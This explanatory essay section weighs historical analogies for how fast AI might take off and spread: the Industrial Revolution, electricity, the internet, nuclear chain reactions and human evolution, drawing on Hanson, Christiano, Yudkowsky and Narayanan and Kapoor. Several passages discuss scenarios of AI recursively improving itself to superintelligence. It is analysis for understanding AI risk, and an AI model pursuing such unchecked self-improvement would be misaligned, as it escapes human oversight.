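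Pope Leo XIV uses the comparison to defend workers. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* addressed social conditions during "the first great industrial revolution". According to USCCB's *Pope Leo* (2025), he said the church was now responding to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that challenge human dignity, justice and labour. The broadcaster DW described this as a call for the church to lead in protecting workers.

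The Industrial Revolution can also reassure investors. *The Cognitive Revolution*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia, surveys current talk of singularity, unemployment and superpower rivalry, then calls its own view "far from dizzying" because people have already been through something similar. As an investor, Sequoia has an obvious interest in the revolution being both enormous and survivable.

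In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) uses economic history to argue for patience. Steam, electricity and computers all took time to deliver their benefits, so the article advises readers to be wary of extreme predictions in either direction.

Of these, Hassabis is the most definite about speed, saying that AI won't keep to the Industrial Revolution's timetable. The Pope's version of the analogy would fit a change lasting ten years or a hundred equally well.

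### How slowly steam worked

The British economy grew faster during the Industrial Revolution, but not by the standards of anyone now forecasting a takeoff. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives these growth rates for total output. The last column follows from the same figures:

| Period | Output, growth per year | Output per worker, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.6% | about zero |
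| 1780–1831 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 1831–73 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 1873–99 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 1899–1913 | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The last column is annual growth in output per worker, which is output growth minus workforce growth. For 1780 to 1831, Crafts attributes 0.8 percentage points of output growth to labour, which has a weight of 0.6 in the calculation, so the workforce must have grown by 0.8/0.6, or 1.3% a year. Subtracting that from output growth of 1.7% leaves 0.4%. Most of the growth in those years came from having more workers, and output per worker rose by less than 4% in a decade, which few people would notice.

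The engine itself developed just as slowly. Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of mines in 1712. It burned about 30 pounds of coal to do the work that James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, did with 12.5. High-pressure engines later cut this to 5 pounds but needed much stronger boilers. Mine owners in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills had no good economic reason to adopt them until the 1840s. The first major railway, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened in 1830, 118 years after Newcomen's engine.

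Steam power in Britain grew exponentially, from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 160,000 in 1830, doubling every 14 years. But it started from so little that in 1830 it had only just caught up with water power, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

Crafts finds that steam had almost no effect on productivity before 1830. It added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points once railways were being built, and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. The working paper puts the delay after Watt's patent at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak at about 100 years after the patent. Both figures are reasonable, since the peak period ran from 81 to 101 years after it. Even at its peak, steam contributed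 less than the 0.68 points that computers and telecoms added in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when people were complaining that computers had not raised productivity.

An economist looking at British statistics in 1800 would have found hardly any trace of Watt's engine, which was then 31 years old, so a technology can be transformative without yet showing up in GDP. This helps Hassabis in the argument with economists only a little, because technologies that never become important don't show up in GDP either.

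The small numbers also weaken the idea that AI is the new steam engine. Steam was never large enough to dominate British growth, and engineers had first developed the major advances in textile machinery for other power sources. Crafts (2021) says in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the first Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention". Kishtainy thinks AI is also a new method of invention, because it offers new ways of coming up with ideas. This version of the comparison comes closest to an intelligence explosion, since people can use a better method of invention to improve the method itself.

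### The decades when wages lagged

Accounts of the Industrial Revolution usually use the hand-loom weaver as their example of a displaced worker. The spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn cheaper, so people bought more cloth and weavers' wages rose. Then manufacturers mechanised weaving too. When Friedrich Engels visited Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he found weavers working 18 hours a day for collapsing pay. The early rise in wages was a poor guide to how mechanisation would later affect weavers.

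Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that weavers were an extreme case of a wider pattern. Output per worker rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and wages began to keep pace only after the middle of the nineteenth century. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain the two phases by two opposing effects of machines. Machines take over tasks and reduce the demand for labour, but they also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as operating telephones or repairing engines. In Britain the second effect took decades to catch up with the first.

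Crafts reads the same history less gloomily, and does not see the first Industrial Revolution as a template for a technology that does major harm to workers' living standards. *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, the University of Sussex's summary of the 2021 paper, describes a change in the mix of jobs rather than a massive loss of them. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because stagnant wages are not the same as falling wages. Steam can also hardly have held down pay across the whole country when it barely affected output, though other machines might have.

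People adjusted to the Industrial Revolution partly over generations. Many weavers never found a better trade, but their grandchildren did. A takeoff lasting a few years would be over before a new generation could grow up.

### Smooth up close, abrupt from a distance

Both sides of the takeoff debate cite the Industrial Revolution as support. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson expected AI to arrive as farming or industry did, through decades or centuries of inventions that each made the next one possible. Nobody could have named the day when industrialisation happened. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point on Christiano's behalf with a chart of British GDP, which rises so smoothly that the Industrial Revolution is hard to find.

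On a chart covering ten thousand years, however, growth over the past three centuries looks almost vertical. According to Mokyr (2018), economies stayed roughly stationary, with slow and reversible growth, for about 97% of recorded history. In the essay *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15.

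Hanson turned the long view into a forecast. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, treats history as a series of eras, each with its own steady doubling time:

| Era | World output doubles every | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

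World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the doubling time settles at 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over from farming, a transition that is only halfway complete in 2020.

Another era with a similar speed-up would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) to 2.3 weeks if growth became 140 times faster, or 1.3 weeks if it became 250 times faster. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

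Hanson later rounded the doubling times to 250,000, 900 and 15 years for a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He predicted that the next era would speed up growth by between 60 and 250 times, with output doubling every week to every month. But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a doubling every three weeks to three months. The faster forecast seems to rely on the 6.3-year doubling time from the earlier paper. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, since either rate would be unlike anything in history.

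Hanson's forecast shows that "gradual" can describe a very fast change. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold. He measures gradualness against the doubling time of the era that is ending. The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, at a time when output had been doubling every 900 years. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a proportionate transition would take only a few years.

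"AI will be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution" can mean that people will have a century or two to adjust, or only about five years. People who find the comparison reassuring are thinking of a century or two. Hanson, whom Yudkowsky's side treats as a gradualist, used the shorter timescale in his calculations.

In Hanson's next era, world output could double every few weeks without an intelligence explosion. He argues that machines only as good as people at most mental work would be enough, because manufacturers could make new workers far faster than parents can raise them, and at a cost that falls as computers get cheaper.

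The size of the speed-up depends on what one counts as an industrial revolution. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates how AI might affect growth from three past industrial revolutions, based on steam, electricity-era technology and computers. The second raised the annual growth rate from 0.54% to 1.20%, and the third raised it to 2.50%. On this count, another industrial revolution would roughly double today's growth rate, so that world output would double about every 12 years. On Hanson's count, it would multiply the growth rate by more than a hundred. Someone who tells the public that AI will be "another industrial revolution" could mean either.

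### Extrapolating from two transitions

Hanson has only two transitions between economic eras to work from. He adds a third by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier era, but concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable to economic output. The date of the next transition is even less certain than its speed. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings of world output, the next era should already have begun, in 1976 or 1996. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next era should begin around 2072.

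The data are also poor. Hanson uses two estimates of the human population for everything before 10,000 BC. Another widely used set of figures covers 10,000 BC to 400 BC. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced these figures to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel thinks growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he sees little evidence that this continued an older trend, and it may have been a one-off change.

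Christiano replied to Garfinkel that the idea of a series of separate eras is itself mostly folklore. He argued that steady acceleration with a lot of random noise is a simpler account and fits the figures since 1500 much better. He accepted that a small sector that outgrows everything else could still cause an abrupt change. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about five percentage points to growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the total, and about ten a year or two later. Steam power grew in the same way, but took 14 years to double.

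In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, another commenter, evidently the researcher David Roodman, agreed that growth may have sped up in separate bursts. But he pointed out that Hanson stops extrapolating early. If an era with a doubling time of weeks can follow ours, then by the same logic another could follow within days, with a doubling time of seconds. The theory of separate eras then also predicts a singularity, which is a reason either for alarm or for distrusting the method.

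Recent growth has followed neither pattern. In Christiano's list of doublings, each took on average about 0.55 times as long as the one before. If that had continued after the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975, all the remaining doublings would have taken 18 years in total, and output would have become infinite in about 1993. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years and the one after it took longer. Under Hanson's model, growth should by now be heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but world output doubles about every 25. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, quoted in *Interesting shallow round up*, add that trend growth in output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam, electricity and computers.

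In IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attributes the takeoff in growth after 1750 to the spread of capitalism, an economic system that depends on growth, rather than to technology. If he is right, the curve gives little reason to expect a new machine to speed up growth again. Hanson could answer that his inference requires only that something speeds up growth, but then it gives no specific reason to expect that AI will be the cause.

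None of this rules out a new era. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, holds that new technologies typically transform societies very gradually, but that AI able to replace people at most work would most closely resemble the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Hanson says it would be foolish to confidently expect the pattern to continue, and also foolish to ignore it. That seems right, but a pattern with only two examples can do little more than leave the possibility open.

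### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

Hassabis's comparison has the advantage of including numbers. AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which multiplies to "a hundred X". Ten times the speed means that eighty years of change would take eight or, in Hassabis's own version, that a century of change would take a decade.

What that hundred means depends on how one measures the original. By Crafts's figures, British output grew about 5.3-fold in the century after 1760, or 2.4 doublings. Applied to output, Hassabis's remark could mean any of these:

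| Reading | Growth in ten years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same growth, ten times faster | 5.3-fold | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Ten times as much added, ten times faster | 44-fold | 46% | 1.8 years |
| Ten Industrial Revolutions in a row, each in a year | 17-million-fold | 430% | 5 months |

Even without "ten times bigger", the first row comes very close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. The other two rows both represent a hundredfold increase. In the second, relative to its starting size, the economy adds on average a hundred times as much output per year as Britain did. In the third, a century of compound growth happens every year.

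The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports the same comparison from a podcast. Its full headline describes the ten revolutions as "compressed into a single decade", which sounds like the third row. Hassabis probably meant something looser than any of the rows, since he was talking about impact in general and called the hundredfold figure "probably an underestimate".

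All three rows describe a change that lasts a decade. By the usual definitions, that is a gradual takeoff, even though Hassabis offers it as a warning. But the decade may not be the length of the takeoff, because it presumably includes the time society takes to absorb AI. AI could go from human level to superintelligence in the first month and then take the rest of the decade to change the economy.

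After this correction the original timetable is useless as a forecast, as a few dates show:

| Event | Years after Watt's patent | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Steam catches up with water power (1830) | 61 | 6 years |
| Wages start to keep pace with output (after about 1850) | about 80 | 8 years |
| Steam's largest effect on productivity (1850–70) | 81 to 101 | 8 to 10 years |
| Leo XIII issues *Rerum Novarum* (1891) | 122 | 12 years |

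Shrinking the dates shortens some of the hardship, so a worker would endure eight years of stagnant pay instead of eighty. But the processes that eventually helped workers wouldn't speed up to match. A child would still take about 18 years to grow up, and parliaments couldn't hold ten elections in the time they used to hold one. In the last row, the church's response comes after the decade is over. Hassabis made a similar point about regulation, saying that AI rules written two years ago would already be ancient history.

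The comparison still gives reasons to watch wages separately from output, to ask who owns the machines, and to expect the first effect on a trade to differ from the last. But it is no basis for predicting how long these changes will take. The factor of ten comes from Hassabis's expectations about AI, not from evidence about the Industrial Revolution.

### Where the comparison breaks down

For takeoff, the most important difference is that steam engines supplied power but didn't help engineers design better engines. Yudkowsky objects to historical analogies in general because he thinks people should look at how the technology works, and here the mechanisms are clearly different. A year of steam power for a Manchester textile mill cost £20.40 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. From 1760 to 1910, the cost of steam power halved only about every 50 years. Crafts remarks that steam had no equivalent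 of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The Industrial Revolution had feedback loops of a sort. Engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more engines. Machines cut the parts for better machines. People also learned to invent more systematically, so each generation of engineers could do more than the last. But all of these loops depended on human inventors, who didn't think any faster in 1850 than in 1750. If AI does the inventing, the slowest step in the loop speeds up, which has no precedent in the history of steam.

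Kishtainy replies that even self-improving machines might not transform the economy quickly. The economist William Nordhaus devised tests for an approaching economic singularity and found that most of the conditions were far from being met, because so much of the economy is physical work that people still have to do, such as poaching eggs, cutting hair and calming crying toddlers. This is a serious objection to forecasts of explosive growth in output, but a weaker one to takeoff, since AI could become far better than people at nearly all intellectual work while people were still needed for physical work.

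The second difference is how quickly people can adopt the technology. Someone had to cast each steam engine, haul it into place and build a factory around it, and workers had to move near the factory. In 1870, a century after Watt's patent, farming and most services still hardly used steam. AI is software, which a company can copy in minutes. Hassabis notes that people all over the world get access to nearly the best AI within a few months of its creation.

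Sceptics answer that copying was never the main cause of delay. Steam required factories, electricity required new production lines and computers required new offices, and firms will have to reorganise again to get the full benefit of AI. Kishtainy expects firms to adapt faster than they did to earlier technologies, as they did with computers. The sceptics' argument holds as long as people do the reorganising. Hanson imagines firms in which copied machine minds hold the key positions, a software update replaces years of training, and slow human committees no longer matter much. Human speed would then no longer limit adoption, but only after AI had become capable of running firms, so this scenario can't explain a rapid change before then.

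The last difference is that industry gave ordinary people cheaper tangible goods early on, while many of AI's benefits are harder to see. The spinning jenny lowered the price of cloth within Watt's lifetime, and anyone who bought a shirt could see the result. A patient who takes a drug that AI helped design will probably credit the doctor, not AI. Hassabis accepts the criticism and says AI companies should stop talking about curing cancer and actually cure it.

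The contrast is weaker than it looks, because chatbots are also a new product that people can use directly, and someone who noticed in 1790 that shirts cost less had no reason to expect railways. People who judge AI today by what it has done for them personally are in the same position. If progress speeds up first in AI research, they may see even less of it than the shirt buyer did.

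## Electricity, the internet, nuclear weapons and human evolution as models of takeoff

People also compare AI with electricity, the internet, nuclear weapons and human evolution, and these comparisons suggest very different speeds. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity, while the chain reaction in an atomic bomb is over in about a millionth of a second. The speeds differ partly because the comparisons are about different things. Electricity and the internet mainly illustrate how quickly a technology spreads, while the bomb and human evolution illustrate how suddenly something can become powerful. A person could believe that AI will improve very suddenly but still take as long to spread as electricity did.

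### Electricity

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research lab Google Brain, popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech at Stanford. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that a Google search for those exact words returned about 37,000 results by January 2020. Kevin Kelly had made much the same comparison in 2014, predicting that the next 10,000 start-ups would each take some existing thing and add AI. Ng's slogan and Kelly's prediction are about how widely people will use AI, and neither includes a date.

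Economists who study general-purpose technologies do discuss timing. Ding and Dafoe explain that such a technology keeps improving, has many kinds of uses across many industries, and brings most of its benefits only when other technologies change to suit it. Screws don't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses them, they only fasten things together. Electricity does qualify, and factories show why its benefits came late. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which meant replacing the whole system of shafts and belts.

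Armed forces also took decades to electrify, and some took much longer than others. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but couldn't take full advantage of the technology because Russia's electrical industry was weak. Russia's electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If AI follows the same pattern, a country could make an early breakthrough and still take decades longer than others to use AI widely.

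### The argument for "normal technology"

The most detailed case for the slow view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using the products, and organisations, habits and laws have to change around them. The speed of each stage is limited, so a sudden advance in the laboratory doesn't transform the economy right away.

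Electricity is their main example of the last stage. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that almost four decades passed between the opening of Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity. Factory owners eventually redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the right arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment. A delay of the same length, starting from the release of ChatGPT, would last until about 2062.

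Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI's adoption looks much faster than that of personal computers, which had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but people had to buy a computer and could try a chatbot for free. The AI figures are more than two years old, so they describe only the start of its adoption.

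Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

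Products can also take a long time to develop even when the method works. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect better data. This took over two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. Much of what workers know is not written down, so an AI system might have to learn it separately inside each organisation.

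Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to take over most of the economy at once. When machines do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. They expect more and more of that work to be specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

### What self-improvement would change

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an intelligence explosion would break this pattern. They allow that AI might one day speed up AI research without limit, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say more explicitly that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks are outside the AI system. An AI that redesigned itself overnight, for example, would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. In a footnote, they concede that their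 whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve this kind of self-improvement.

They also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools, and that AI is one of those tools, so AI alone should be compared with people using AI. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because elections are partly random and good forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. Chess is different because calculating speed decides the game.

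Many readers took the essay as a forecast that AI would stop improving, and interest in it rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this reaction strange, because they expect the effects of AI to be gradual even if its abilities keep growing rapidly. Their argument from electricity is therefore about diffusion. Someone could accept it and still think that an AI in a laboratory will go from human level to superintelligence in a month. To rule that out, they need their separate claims about superintelligence and research bottlenecks, which the history of electric motors does little to support.

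### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

According to *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the columnist Ezra Klein presented the essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, as "two different visions" of the near future. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. The first of the six claims it disputes is that AI will diffuse slowly.

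Electricity is a weak precedent for how long AI will take to deploy. People spent decades learning by trial and error how to reorganise factories around electric motors, whereas a capable enough AI could itself plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. Christiano expects the delay to shrink gradually, from long for today's AI to short for very powerful AI.

Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's position. He argued that a flawless AI translator wouldn't remove the legal barriers to trade and migration, and that where building houses is illegal, it will be illegal for AI to build them. The best-known advocate of fast takeoff therefore agrees that institutions will hold back AI's effect on the economy, but he doesn't think they have to delay takeoff.

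In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost entirely for research on better AI, so that outsiders see little until late and then feel the change suddenly. AI can't replace every job until the most cautious hospital or law firm adopts it, but the first disaster could happen anywhere, and regulation wouldn't slow down criminals. Narayanan predicts that the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies.

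Narayanan named several things that would change his mind. One is an AI that trains on games and simulations and then does well at messy real tasks. Another is an agent that can reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He also said it would be very strong evidence if AI companies began letting their own systems lead teams and control large sums of money. These tests are useful because people could observe the results before any effect on GDP.

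*Lab vs. Life* raises what may be the most important question, whether each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. Suppose superintelligence is ten such advances away. Reaching it would take 30 years if each advance needs three years of real-world experience, but only two and a half if each needs three months in a laboratory. An AI that became superb at programming might also pick up general skills, such as planning, that would help it in other fields without much new data.

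*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change, are probably closer to right about the job market in 2035. But it argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, even if the transition is slow.

### The internet

The internet is an easy comparison for the public because many adults remember first getting online, while few remember life before electricity. Narayanan says that running a company without AI will one day seem as absurd as running one without the internet does now. Makrehchi places AI fourth in a series of computing revolutions, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. In each, machines took over some human task and ordinary people soon got access, while a few large companies dominated production.

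The internet spread through homes in rich countries within about two decades. Businesses took longer to reorganise around it, and the Mozilla Foundation says the internet took decades to spread across the economy despite rapid early innovation. The foundation sees the same slow adoption with AI in medicine. Software has long been able to transcribe a conversation, but clinics have struggled to use it for patient notes because it sometimes adds things nobody said.

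Someone who pictures AI as another internet expects years of noticeable change, with time to learn. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, people get less time to adjust to AI. In the 1990s people heard about the internet, decided that a computer cost too much, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and bought a slow dial-up connection a few years later. By then they had some practice, and there weren't many websites to visit. With AI, a new feature reaches everyone on the day of its release, and people have to decide at once whether to use it, while others tell them they will fall behind if they don't.

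Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling of unusual speed as a cognitive bias, but later decided it had a real cause. That cause could help explain why half of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll said AI was moving faster than they expected. Respondents may be noticing how often they have to make decisions about AI, which can increase even if AI improves at a steady rate.

The guide also criticizes a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are useless until other people join, and Netflix charged for a subscription. ChatGPT then took roughly a year to gain its next 100 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

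The release of GPT-5 complicates the slow view, however. It came with a switch that chose the right model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This happened because a company changed a default setting, without users learning anything or changing their habits. Dial-up internet didn't allow that kind of diffusion.

Comparing AI to the internet also leaves out takeoff. Connections got faster and websites multiplied, but people still did their own thinking and engineered the internet themselves. Someone who expects AI to develop "like the internet" has an idea of how people will adopt it, but no particular idea of what happens after it reaches human level.

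### Nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky uses nuclear physics to argue that a small improvement can have an enormous effect. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. Let *m* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of *m* multiplied by itself *n* times. Starting with 1,000 neutrons gives:

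| *m* | After 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 368 | none |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | about 2,700 | about 22 million |

A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, fewer than one further fission, and grows until something stops it if the average is above one. The engineering difference between 0.999 and 1.001 is tiny, but it determines whether the reaction dies out or grows.

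Yudkowsky used the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which physicists achieved in Chicago in 1942, to answer Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He agreed that this would be true in some sense. About an hour before the physicists succeeded, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost good enough to sustain a reaction. In the same way, a mediocre self-improver might exist, but too briefly to affect the economy or warn anyone.

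Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself make growth fast, however. At an *m* of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations. In a bomb, where a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, that takes about seven millionths of a second. If a "generation" in AI is a month of research, the same doubling takes about 58 years. A fast takeoff requires either very short rounds of improvement or an *m* that climbs well above 1 soon after crossing it. Yudkowsky argues for both, but his arguments are based on his views about AI, and the physics only illustrates them.

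Christiano imagined a smoother transition. At some point AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The speed doubles again perhaps six months later, then again three months after that, and so on. By the formula in the first section, all these later doublings would fit into a year. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting that people would already have seen research double in speed before that year began.

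Scholars who write about AI policy mostly draw on the history of the bomb rather than the physics of the chain reaction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several study the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had built one. If AI followed the same timetable, there would be about seven years of warning, far longer than a chain reaction takes. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers with similar security would also have rivals close behind them. A leading company would then have little time to work on safety once it had powerful AI.

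Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that software is much harder to detect than a uranium plant. Most scholars in the review also reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI isn't a weapon. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful because it gives people concepts such as deterrence and shows which policies would fail. For example, if inspectors can count warheads but not copies of a program, an AI treaty couldn't rely on the same kind of inspection.

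The early nuclear years also show that shock can make people take radical ideas seriously. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the American version of the plan, apparently seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But people who expect AI to produce similar alarm may be too optimistic. Yudkowsky cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a counterexample, in which people watched a crisis grow and failed to react in proportion. He says the pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators still approved things at their usual pace.

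The bomb is also a weak model of takeoff because physicists could calculate the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction and measure how close they were, but nobody knows where the equivalent threshold for AI is, or whether there is only one. It is a poor guide to what happens after the threshold is crossed, too, because the explosion scatters the fuel and ends the reaction almost immediately, and nuclear weapons don't design better nuclear weapons. Makrehchi adds that building a bomb requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its files are public.

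### Human evolution

The evolution comparison has mattered more to specialists than to the public. Human brains are modified ape brains, yet only humans have built nuclear plants. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes, carry water and outwit each other, and the same abilities turned out to work for metallurgy and physics. He argues that a modest change in design can therefore produce a mind that is good at a huge range of new things, and that AI developers might stumble on such a change.

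Yudkowsky also uses the comparison to estimate the speed of takeoff. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking, with inventions such as writing and science, to building simple AI. That is a very short time in evolutionary terms, and he translates it into a gap of a month, or possibly an hour, between AI that is mediocre at self-improvement and AI that is great at it. He didn't show how he got these figures, but simple arithmetic happens to produce both, given that AI research was 65 years old when he wrote.

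| Those 65 years stand for | 10,000 years as a share of it | The same share of 65 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million years since humans and chimpanzees split | 0.14% | About a month |
| 4 billion years of life on Earth | 0.00025% | About an hour and a half |

Biology gives no basis for choosing a row, or for assuming that research years correspond to evolutionary years at all. The comparison can make a sudden leap seem possible, but it provides no way to estimate how many days the leap would take.

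Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless at engineering because natural selection favored survival and reproduction, not technological ability. A process that steadily improves one thing can cause abrupt changes in another as a side effect. But AI companies deliberately make their systems more useful, so usefulness should improve fairly smoothly. On this view, the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be worth a good fraction of a human worker.

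*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this reply into two claims. One is that humans would have emerged less abruptly if evolution had been selecting all along for the ability to build up culture, meaning knowledge that each generation passes on to the next. The other is that AI developers will keep looking for whatever makes AI more capable. A comment on the paper argues that simple changes to the ape brain probably existed, and that what matters is whether AI developers would overlook similar changes. Evolution might have overlooked them because the first animals with a little culture may have gained almost nothing from it, while a company that could sell the result would have a reason to look harder.

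Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, saying that it gives a reason why AI might develop differently from humans and then assumes that the difference will make progress smooth. He also thinks that many human inventions were abrupt even though people were trying to make something useful. In his view, no earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas now has a tenth of its market value, and no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could explain almost any event this way afterwards, and challenged him to make predictions.

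In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The result was at least four times as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so it is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. But it concerns how quickly AI gets good at mathematics, and doesn't show that AI's usefulness jumps the way human power did. Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy.

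Others doubt that the human case applies to AI. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Most of what an ape learns dies with it, but once humans could teach each other in detail, knowledge began to accumulate and progress sped up enormously. AI developers already save what their systems learn and train new systems on humanity's accumulated writing, so AI can't get that boost again, though it might get a different one, for example from copying itself. With only one species to study, nobody can tell how often small changes to a mind have such large effects.

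### Whether a comparison changes what people expect

There seems to be no published experiment testing whether different historical analogies change how fast the public expects AI to advance. Hatz's review starts from the idea that analogies shape how people understand new technology, but the works it covers are about policy and don't test that idea on readers.

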